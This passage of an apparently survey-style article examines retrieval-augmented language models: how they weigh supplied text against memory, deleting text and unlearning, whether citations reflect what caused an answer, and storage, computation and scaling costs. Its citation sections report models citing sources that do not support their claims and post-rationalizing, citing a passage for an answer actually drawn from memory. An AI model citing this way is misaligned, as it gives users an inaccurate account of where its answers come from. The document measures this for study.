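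Without any added text, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer in memory for the text to override. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, set a harder test by using only facts on which a model gave the same answer to every wording of the question. They then showed the model passages that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly, for example by claiming that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

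When told to answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its own answer. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 with an absurd one and 33.7 with a plausible one. Strong models thus have trouble both relying only on a passage and ignoring it. Most updates to a corpus are plausible, so they should reduce accuracy by less than 31 points.

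The form of the prompt also affects whether a model relies on the supplied text or its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". As in the work of Longpre and colleagues, larger models kept the memorised answer more often, partly because the smallest models did not know many of the facts. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the passage's answer, by a median of 19 points. Further training after pre-training had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and the instruction-trained Ministral models rely on it more.

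Facts that change over time may be the hardest to update this way. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models were less likely to adopt a passage's answer when a fact was changeable, and changeability predicted their behaviour better than how well known the fact was. These are the facts operators most need to update, but Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable ones, such as who directed a film.

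### Removing text

Once a passage is deleted from the index, the system can no longer retrieve it. Atlas's developers used this to check whether exam questions in the corpus had inflated its MMLU score. They estimated by hand that 2.8 per cent of the questions had leaked through passages from the web. When they filtered out the suspect passages and ran the reader again, the score fell only from 56.4 to 55.8. A similar check on a closed-book model would normally require retraining it without those passages.

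However, deleting a text removes its influence completely only if no network in the system was trained on it. Min and colleagues can guarantee this for SILO because the restricted text was never in its training data. Atlas used the same passages for its index and its pre-training, so its parameters may retain some of what an operator deletes. The same applies to a chatbot that searches a company's files but runs on a model trained on much of the web. The operator must also delete any copies and quotations elsewhere in the corpus.

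Removing text from a model's parameters is much less certain to work. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich reported that they had effectively erased a language model's ability to recall Harry Potter. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got the model to mention the series repeatedly in fewer than a dozen attempts. In one reply, it correctly linked the word "muggle" to the Harry Potter books but named Terry Pratchett as their author. The test was small and informal, but a few such replies are enough to refute a claim of complete removal.

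Developers can also plan for removal before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on text that included all seven Harry Potter books. The design ties each source to a component called a sink. With the Harry Potter sink active, the model continues the first book's opening words with a jumble of names from the series, such as Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. The developers had to divide the training text into sources in advance, while the operator of a datastore can delete a single passage at any time.

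## Do the retrieved passages show why the model answered as it did?

A retrieval-augmented model can show the passages its reader received. A closed-book model has nothing comparable, so researchers have described retrieval as a way to make models more interpretable. They have used "interpretable" to mean three things: seeing which passages the system retrieved, checking whether the passages support the answer, and knowing whether the passages caused it.

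Suppose a chatbot answers that the UK's currency is the pound and displays a passage it retrieved about sterling. The user can check that the passage supports the answer, but can't tell from the display whether the language model used it. The model may also have "pound" stored in its parameters, in which case it might have given the same answer with a passage about football.

The designs of RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder and Atlas guarantee a list of retrieved passages, but they don't force the answer to agree with those passages or depend on them. kNN-LM is a partial exception, because it adds the neighbours' prediction to the network's own at the output. In the "Dickens wrote" example, the neighbours supplied exactly 0.19 of the final probability of 0.34 for "Oliver". The contribution of the retrieved text can't be separated this way when a network processes that text in its layers.

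### Evidence from REALM, RAG and Atlas

Guu and colleagues argued that users need to know where an answer comes from before they can trust it. They illustrated REALM's interpretability with a sentence about constructing an equilateral triangle with a straightedge and compass, which is possible "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT gave the missing word, "Fermat", a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved a passage explaining that a regular polygon with 257 sides can be constructed because 257 is a Fermat prime. With this passage, REALM gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0. Averaged over the top eight passages, the probability was 0.129.

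These figures also show a weakness in the retrieval. If one passage makes the word certain and the average is only 0.129, the retriever cannot have given that passage a probability above 0.129. The comparison with BERT does not isolate the passage's effect, because REALM had additional training. A better test would compare REALM's predictions when given this passage with its predictions when given the empty one.

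RAG's formula offers something more systematic. It divides the probability of each word among the passages, and the share of passage z is

share(z) = p(z|x) · p(y|z,x) / p(y|x)

Lewis and colleagues used such shares to show that RAG drew on different passages for the two Hemingway titles in its quiz clue. However, a passage can have a large share without affecting the answer. Suppose the retriever gives the sterling passage a probability of 0.7 and the euro passage 0.3, and the reader gives "pound" a probability of 0.9 with either passage. The sterling passage's share is 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.7, although swapping it for the euro passage would not change the probability of "pound". The shares are informative when they differ from the retriever's probabilities, because the reader's prediction then depends on which passage it has.

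Atlas's developers examined retrieved passages on a larger scale. They fine-tuned the model on five examples from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and looked at what it retrieved for the test questions. About 85 per cent of the passages came from web pages and the rest from Wikipedia, which supplied 73 per cent of the passages for abstract algebra but only 3 per cent for moral scenarios. The developers also read the passages behind 50 correct answers:

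| What the passages contained | Share of the 50 questions |
|---|---|
| Background that was at least partly useful | 44% |
| All the information needed, stated plainly | 26% |
| Nothing that obviously helped | 28% |
| The question word for word, with its answer | 2% |

The passages therefore settled the question in only 28 per cent of cases. Luck could explain many of the cases in which nothing obviously helped. If Atlas picked one of the four options at random whenever it lacked the answer, about 14.5 points of its overall score of 56.4 per cent would come from lucky guesses, or roughly a quarter of its correct answers.

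Atlas also did better when the correct option appeared more often in the retrieved passages. Its accuracy was 55 per cent when the option's text did not appear and 77 per cent when it appeared more than 15 times. But this is only a correlation. An answer that many web pages mention is probably also better represented in the reader's parameters, so questions with such answers may be easier even without retrieval.

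Inspection was more clearly useful for finding test questions that had leaked into the corpus. The developers picked out questions that shared a run of words with a retrieved passage, at least three-quarters of the question's length, and checked them by hand. They estimated that 2.8 per cent had leaked, though this method would miss paraphrases. Removing the suspect passages lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so for most of the leaked questions the leaked text apparently made no difference to whether Atlas was right. The developers could not have established this just by reading the passages.

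### Good answers with useless passages

RAG sometimes answered correctly from its parameters when none of the passages it retrieved contained the answer, so a user could not have verified those answers by reading the passages.

Lewis and colleagues also describe a more extreme failure, which they call retrieval collapse. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever began returning the same passages whatever the input. The reader learned to ignore them, and RAG did no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest this may happen because such tasks depend less on facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker training signal. Users who inspected the passages would have learned nothing about the output.

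In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that their system could answer questions without relying on the passages it retrieved, even though it topped a public leaderboard. They built the system for ELI5, a dataset of questions that need paragraph-length answers, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question. They replaced these with random Wikipedia passages, without retraining the model, and compared the answers.

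The answers scored 24.42 with retrieved passages and 24.20 with random ones on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human answers. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of long answers, since copying the question five times scored 20.0, more than RAG's 16.1. But human judges saw little difference either. They preferred the answer based on retrieved passages in 40 per cent of comparisons and the one based on random passages in 33 per cent, with no preference in the rest. When the system was set to produce more varied text, they slightly preferred the answers based on random passages, by 37 per cent to 31.

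Krishna and colleagues also measured what share of an answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. It was 52.3 per cent when the model wrote with those passages and 51.2 per cent when it wrote without them, so shared vocabulary is weak evidence that a model used a source.

One likely cause is that at least 81 per cent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could often rely on what it had learned in training. Another is that the Reddit users' answers shared little wording with the Wikipedia passages, so training did little to teach the model to use them. Krishna and colleagues note that short factual questions may be different, because the answer often appears word for word in the right passage. With Atlas, for example, most of the correct answers about facts that change over time changed when its developers swapped the index.

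### Do cited sources support the claims?

Many current systems attach citations to individual sentences, so a user can check each claim against the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for six of the models, in per cent.

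| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |

For most of these models, citations nearly always link to a relevant page, but the page may not support the claim, so users have to read it to check. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when combining more of them.

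Their method probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. If a citation follows several uncited sentences, the program assigns it to all of them, though it may apply only to the last. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites different results from two other benchmarks. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On the other, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these tests.

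Retrieval architectures used to guarantee that the model had received the listed passages, but research agents may not. Often one agent searches, another condenses the results into notes, and a main agent, called the orchestrator, writes the report largely from those notes. The pages listed at the end may therefore be several steps removed from the text that the orchestrator received. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open systems of this kind by comparing sentences from each agent with that agent's input.

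Agents that summarised a single document made errors in 0.9 per cent of sentences in one system and 14.9 per cent in another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62 per cent of sentences. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31 per cent of these were statements that its input did not fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the information was in the input but the link to its source was missing or incomplete. These figures are approximate, because the automatic classification agreed with human judges on 76 per cent of the 50 sentences they checked.

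### Testing whether a passage caused the answer

A cited passage can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model may produce the answer from its parameters and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. Checking whether the passage supports the answer cannot detect this, so researchers have to change the passages and see what happens to the answer.

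The simplest change is to remove one passage z from the retrieved set R and run the model again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define the influence of a passage as

influence(z) = KL( p(· | x, R) ‖ p(· | x, R without z) )

One test removes each retrieved passage in turn and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. With ten passages, this takes 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi applied it only to selected examples. Their software did not provide the probabilities, so they compared the generated texts and citations instead.

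One question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the cited passages had little effect on the output, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed it noticeably. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score counts changes in wording and the threshold is set so that about half the passages normally count as influential. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the removed passage had no influence, since the probabilities may have shifted without changing the most likely words, or another passage may contain the same fact.

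Researchers can also alter a fact instead of removing it, as Longpre and colleagues did to measure memorisation. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this method to answers with citations. They altered a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and their titles, and counted an answer as coming from memory if it still gave the original value. Leaving the titles unchanged had roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory. The table gives the results for six open models, in per cent.

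| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from memory that had a citation | Answers from passages that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

Most answers followed the passages, but the four larger models cited a source almost as often when they answered from memory. The rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 8.5 per cent of answers came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of cases, this model gave the false value, added the value it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

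Removing a passage and altering it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it caused the answer. Suppose a reader gives "pound" a probability of 0.9 with the sterling passage and 0.85 with no passage. Removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged, so the passage seems irrelevant. But if someone edits it to name the florin as the UK's currency, the reader may well answer "florin", so the passage seems decisive. The original passage and the reader's memory were each enough to produce "pound", so there may be no single answer to which one caused it.

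This may be why removing passages one at a time did poorly when Abbas and colleagues tested ways to detect when a model answers from memory. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. Abbas and colleagues still consider this method too inaccurate to use, because it mainly detects what the model knew rather than what it used to answer.

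Automatic checks of whether the passages supported the answer were no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, but their own test suggests that the checkers were also weak. After the substitution, no passage contained the value the model had given from memory, so a perfect checker should have detected the mismatch. Even a perfect checker would fail with unaltered passages, because the cited passage could support an answer the model gave from memory.

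Another test leaves the supporting passage unchanged and adds words to a different one. Wallat and colleagues reason that if the answer stays the same, irrelevant additions should not change a faithful citation. They took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval, and added them to other passages. The model then cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when that passage was chosen at random, and in 57 per cent when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited.

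Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, though the article on Ledger was still among the passages. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on web pages.

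The control showed that raw counts can be badly misleading. When the planted words went into a passage the model had already cited for another claim, it cited that passage somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, but it cited the passage every time without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. However, Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the whole test could be interpreted differently, because once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that summary.

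All these tests rely on the model's output as evidence of what happened inside it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to look inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model twice on the same question, once with a passage that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation.

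For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant passage stated that Kampala is Uganda's capital. The model's early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the passage and the question. Copying the vector at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or suppress the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. The vector at the answer had less influence than van Dort and Heuss would have expected if citing depended on how the model had found the answer. The model therefore seems to rely heavily on matching names when deciding whether to cite, and this process may run alongside the one that produces the answer. Van Dort and Heuss traced this mechanism in one model, using a single short passage at a time, so it better explains whether the model cites at all than how it chooses among several passages.

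## Does retrieval save parameters and computation?

Researchers who call retrieval efficient usually mean that it saves parameters, but efficiency also depends on the computation needed to train the model and to produce each answer, and on the storage needed for the corpus and its index. A small model with a large index can have far fewer parameters than the model it replaces and still need more storage, or more computation per answer.

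A common rule of thumb is that a network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about six for each token it trains on.

### Fewer parameters

REALM provided some of the first evidence that retrieval can save parameters. With 330 million parameters, it scored 40.4 exact match on Natural Questions, while the largest closed-book T5 scored 34.5 with 11.3 billion, 34 times as many. Guu and colleagues point out that T5 also had the advantage of pre-training on more than 100,000 reading-comprehension examples from SQuAD, which REALM never used. All of REALM could run on one machine with a 12-gigabyte graphics processor.

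REALM and T5 differ in many ways besides retrieval. RETRO, which retrieves again after every 64 tokens, allows a closer comparison because Borgeaud and colleagues also tested a transformer with the same main network but no retrieval. On Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5 and the transformer without retrieval scored 30.4. Adding retrieval therefore raised the score by about 15 points and the number of parameters by 8 per cent.

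RETRO is better known for Borgeaud and colleagues' larger claim that it predicts text in the Pile about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which have 175 and 178 billion parameters, with 25 times fewer parameters. The ratio is nearer 23 or 24 if the parameters that retrieval adds are counted. Their detailed results leave out GPT-3 because Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher beat it on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO outperformed Jurassic-1 and Gopher on most parts, but on mathematics problems and technical chat logs it did no better than the transformer without retrieval.

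The gain from retrieval did not shrink as the models grew from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. On some datasets, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times bigger. The gain was largest on Wikipedia articles and web pages, and smallest on summaries of articles that were not in the database.

### How much of RETRO's gain is copying?

A model that retrieves from trillions of tokens may find the test text itself. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but this filter missed some overlaps. The effect is visible in RETRO's perplexity on WikiText-103 with different databases, including MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code.

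| Database | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (transformer without retrieval) | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| A tenth of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| All of MassiveText | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

Borgeaud and colleagues attributed the last figure partly to leaked text. To measure the effect of leakage, they split test texts into chunks of up to 64 tokens, retrieved the ten nearest training chunks for each, and found the longest run of tokens that the test chunk shared with any of them. Long shared runs helped RETRO more than they helped the transformer without retrieval. But RETRO also predicted better than that transformer on chunks that shared at most eight tokens in a row with their neighbours, and on Wikipedia articles that people had added or heavily edited after the database was complete. Borgeaud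 and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of the gain.

A model can still copy some text when a chunk shares a run of eight tokens. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) therefore examined individual tokens in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and trained it on an open collection of 52 billion tokens. For each token in the test text, they measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in a retrieved neighbour. If the test text reads "the currency of Britain is the pound" and a neighbour contains "the UK's currency is the pound", the count for "pound" is three, because both contain "is the pound" but the words before it differ.

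Retrieval lowered the model's average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 11 per cent. The reduction was 42 per cent on computer code, which programmers often reuse word for word, and 3 per cent on Wikipedia. Almost all of the overall reduction came from tokens that also appeared in a neighbour. When the count was five, the loss was 6 per cent of the loss on tokens with no overlap. On tokens without overlap, retrieval helped in some cases and hurt in others, and was slightly harmful overall.

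Copying is sometimes correct. If the next word is a name that appears in a neighbour, a model that uses the neighbour correctly will reproduce it, and this method counts the result as overlap. But the finding weakens the comparison with a model ten times larger. A larger model improves its predictions in many ways, whereas Norlund and colleagues found an improvement only where the needed word was already in the retrieved text. Their model was small and retrieved from about a fortieth as much text as RETRO. They expect larger RETRO models to predict the non-overlapping tokens better, but they think this would come from the larger network rather than retrieval.

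### The size of the index

Retrieval's largest resource demand is storage. RETRO's database for all of MassiveText takes up 93 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO model take up 15 gigabytes, and those of Jurassic-1 take up 356. Compared with Jurassic-1, RETRO thus saves about 340 gigabytes of weights but adds more than 250 times as much in stored text and embeddings. However, much of a database can be on ordinary disks, which are cheaper per gigabyte than the fast graphics processor memory that normally has to hold a model's weights.

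Atlas shows how large the index becomes when it, too, has to be in fast memory. Its corpus has 37 million Wikipedia passages and 350 million passages from the web, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. At two bytes per number, the embeddings take up

387,000,000 × 768 × 2 bytes ≈ 594 gigabytes

which is close to the 587 gigabytes that Izacard and colleagues report. The index contains about 297 billion numbers, 27 times as many as the model has parameters. A parameter count leaves all of them out.

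An index still works well when compressed. Izacard and colleagues used product quantisation, which cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the ID of the most similar entry in a small table of standard pieces. For example, a vector of 768 numbers can be cut into 128 pieces of six numbers. With 256 standard pieces for each position, each ID takes one byte, so the vector shrinks from 1,536 bytes to 128. An index of 387 million passages then takes about 50 gigabytes.

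Izacard and colleagues reduced the index to 50 gigabytes, small enough for a single large graphics processor, without making the answers much worse. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Atlas that had learned Natural Questions from 64 examples. The Wikipedia index alone shrank from 49 gigabytes to 4. The text of the passages takes up another 130 gigabytes but can stay on disk.

Google's PaLM, one of the models Atlas was compared with, has 540 billion parameters, or 1,080 gigabytes of weights. Atlas has 22 gigabytes of weights, and 202 gigabytes in total with the compressed index and the text. It has about a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters but needs about a fifth of the storage. Atlas has to keep 72 of its 202 gigabytes in fast memory, a fifteenth of the fast memory PaLM needs.

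### The cost of reading passages

A closed-book model processes only the question, perhaps 15 tokens, while a retrieval-augmented model also processes the passages, which may contain thousands of tokens. The table estimates the computation for four systems, all fine-tuned on the full training set of Natural Questions, using the rule of two operations per parameter per token. The estimates exclude the computation needed to search for passages and write the answer. They assume that half the parameters of the T5-based systems are in the encoder, the part that processes the input. The token counts are estimates based on the number and length of the passages.

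| System | Parameters | Input tokens per question | Operations per question | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 11.3 billion | 15 | 0.17 trillion | 34.5 |
| REALM, 5 passages | 330 million | 1,500 | 0.33 trillion | 40.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 100 passages | 770 million | 25,000 | 19 trillion | 51.4 |
| Atlas, 20 passages | 11 billion | 2,300 | 25 trillion | 60.4 |

REALM has 1/34 as many parameters as T5 but probably needs about twice as much computation per question. Its reader, with about 110 million parameters, is roughly a hundredth the size of T5 but processes a hundred times as many tokens. Fusion-in-Decoder and Atlas need more than a hundred times as much computation as the closed-book model. The delay users notice grows much less than the computation, because a graphics processor can handle an input's tokens in parallel.

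RETRO avoids most of this computation by giving the retrieved text to a separate small encoder with about 19 million parameters. It retrieves two neighbours of 128 tokens for every 64-token chunk, so the encoder processes four retrieved tokens for each token of the main text. This adds only about 1 per cent to the computation of the 7.5-billion-parameter model. Searching the full database takes 10 milliseconds and happens once per chunk. RETRO therefore uses less computation than a model of Jurassic-1's size, although it answered fewer questions correctly than Fusion-in-Decoder.

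### The cost of training

Izacard and colleagues estimate that training Atlas took 3.5 × 10²² operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 5 × 10²³ for Gopher. Nearly all of Atlas's total comes from the original pre-training of T5 rather than from training with retrieval. The models also differ in size, design and training text, so it is unclear from the totals how much of the difference is due to retrieval.

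Shao, He and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* by adding retrieval to existing models. They built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, about five-sixths of it general web text and the rest books, scientific papers, code and other specialised sources. The system put the three best 256-word chunks into the model's prompt, along with five examples of the task.

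Testing many datastore sizes would normally require a separate index for each. Shao and colleagues instead searched the full datastore once and saved a long list of results for each query. To simulate a datastore with a tenth of the text, they kept each passage on the list with a probability of one in ten and used the best three that remained. This very likely gives the same results as a real datastore of that size, and it took less than a tenth of the computation.

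Perplexity fell steadily as the datastore grew, with no sign of levelling off at 1.4 trillion tokens. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B with a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B without retrieval. A larger datastore also helped on MMLU, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. On medical exam questions, only the weaker Llama 2 7B clearly benefited. Shao and colleagues suspect that these tests depend more on reasoning, and that the datastore contained too little medical text.

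Adding text to a datastore takes much less computation than training on it. The retriever used by Shao and colleagues has 177 million parameters and processes each token once, which takes about 0.35 billion operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 42 billion, or 119 times as many. Embedding their entire datastore therefore takes about as much computation as training such a model on 12 billion tokens. They found that models with retrieval did better than models without it when both used the same total computation for training and indexing.

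This comparison used versions of the Pythia and OLMo models saved partway through training. A model trained to stop at that point might have scored higher, with or without retrieval. Comparing models at equal training computation also leaves out the computation and storage needed to run them. Three retrieved chunks add about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, and uncompressed embeddings for the whole datastore would take up six or seven terabytes.

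A datastore can help even when it holds only text that the model has already trained on. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, retrieved from standard pre-training datasets and improved results on MMLU, mathematics problems and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The gains remained after they removed passages that overlapped with the tests. Retrieval improved MMLU results about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training computation would. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 percentage points on MMLU when it also used additional computation at test time to work through the retrieved text. Pre-training evidently fails to extract a good deal of the usable information in the text. But retrieval adds computation to every question, which offsets part of the computation saved in training.

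### A scaling law for pre-training and retrieval

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers should divide a body of text between training and a datastore, which the results above don't settle. The researchers trained their own models so that they knew exactly what text each had processed. They used the design of OLMo-2, an open language model, in six sizes from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained the models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The datastores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, and each larger datastore contained the smaller ones. In the main experiments, the models had not trained on the datastore text. The system retrieved five passages for each question and used the same retriever throughout.

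The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, given the question and the passages. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of pre-training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. Without retrieval, the loss follows the usual pattern for language models:

P(N, D) = A · N^−α + B · D^−β + L₀

More parameters and more training text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns, towards a floor L₀. Singh and colleagues then subtract a term for retrieval:

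L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^−δ · (D / 10N)^−ζ · log(1 + ηR)

The other letters are constants fitted separately for each of nine tests. A positive δ means that a given datastore helps smaller models more, and a positive ζ means that it helps models with less training per parameter more. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. With the same datastore and the same amount of training per parameter, a model a tenth the size gains about four times as much (10^0.60). Ten times as much training per parameter divides the gain by about 1.8 (10^0.26).

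Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test reasoning with everyday knowledge. Singh and colleagues also fitted the formula without certain models, then predicted how those models would perform with retrieval. The predictions were off by 6.3 per cent on average, compared with 7.0 per cent for a simpler formula in which every model gains equally, so the interaction improves the predictions only modestly. Predictions for a model size absent from the fit were less accurate, especially for the smallest size.

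A small datastore provided most of the benefit. With one datastore token per parameter, models achieved a median of 91 per cent of the largest gain observed, even though some datastores had 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, one token per parameter is about a quarter of Wikipedia's text.

This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, whose models kept improving up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The content of the passages may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues read some of them and found that they were often on the right topic but did not always contain the answer. A small random sample of the web probably contains something on the topic of most questions, which makes a plausible answer more likely, but finding the one page that states an obscure fact takes a far larger collection. Consistent with this, the models' exact-match scores on Natural Questions and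 SimpleQA barely changed across the experiments, so Singh and colleagues could not fit a law to them.

The formula also provides little information about very small datastores. On every test, the fitted value of η was the highest allowed, one million. With that value, increasing the datastore from 1 to 20 billion tokens raises log(1 + ηR) only from 13.8 to 16.8. The data thus describe the flat part of the curve but don't show where retrieval begins to help.

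Retrieval also helps when the datastore contains text the model has already trained on. Singh and colleagues tested this on models with 728 million parameters or more, and found that retrieving from their training text gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from retrieving unseen text. This fits the results of Fang and colleagues. Unseen text had the largest advantage for models with little training, and almost none for those with a lot. Developers therefore don't have to withhold much text from training to retrieve from it later.

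The fitted law can also be used to estimate how many additional pre-training tokens would have produced the same improvement as one datastore token. On Natural Questions, the estimate is 0.23 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. Across the tests, adding a token to the datastore began to help more than training on one more token at around five training tokens per parameter. The estimate rises with training mainly because further training brings smaller and smaller gains, so a datastore token can replace many training tokens and still bring only a small improvement.

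These rates count tokens, not computation, and the experiments used a large retriever, with 8 billion parameters. Embedding the largest datastore for the 30-million-parameter model took almost 12 times as much computation as training the model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about a quarter as much as training. The compressed index for 20 billion tokens needed only about 4 gigabytes, and the text needed up to 80 more.

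The five passages could fill the model's entire input of 4,096 tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, embedding the question and processing the passages took about 12 trillion operations per question. After roughly 50 million questions, this extra computation equals that used for pre-training. For a popular service, it would soon outweigh any computation saved in training.

### More probable answers and more correct answers

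Retrieval appears to help small models most when the measure is perplexity, but Singh and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy. They fitted the same formula to the error rate on the six multiple-choice tests that gave stable results. The table shows ζ for both measures. A positive value means that models with less training per parameter gain more from retrieval, and a negative value means the reverse.

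| Test | ζ for perplexity of the correct answer | ζ for error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| HellaSwag | 0.28 | −0.92 |
| SciQ | 0.07 | −0.75 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.16 | −0.60 |
| ARC Easy | 0.10 | −0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.16 | −0.82 |

On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ten times as much training per parameter reduces the gain in log-probability by about a fifth but triples the gain in accuracy. When performance is measured by error rate, the exponent for model size, δ, is also negative on all six tests, so larger models gain more correct answers.

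Both trends can be true at once because a model chooses correctly only when the right answer is more probable than each wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.02. A passage on the topic raises these to 0.04 and 0.08. The right answer is now four times as probable as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might start at 0.10 and 0.11 and move to 0.14 and 0.12. Its probability for the right answer has risen by only 40%, but it now chooses correctly.

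Singh and colleagues supported this explanation with an intermediate measure, which scores the probability of the right option relative to the others without requiring a choice. On five of the six tests, its trends went in the same direction as those for the error rate. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the measure takes wrong answers into account.

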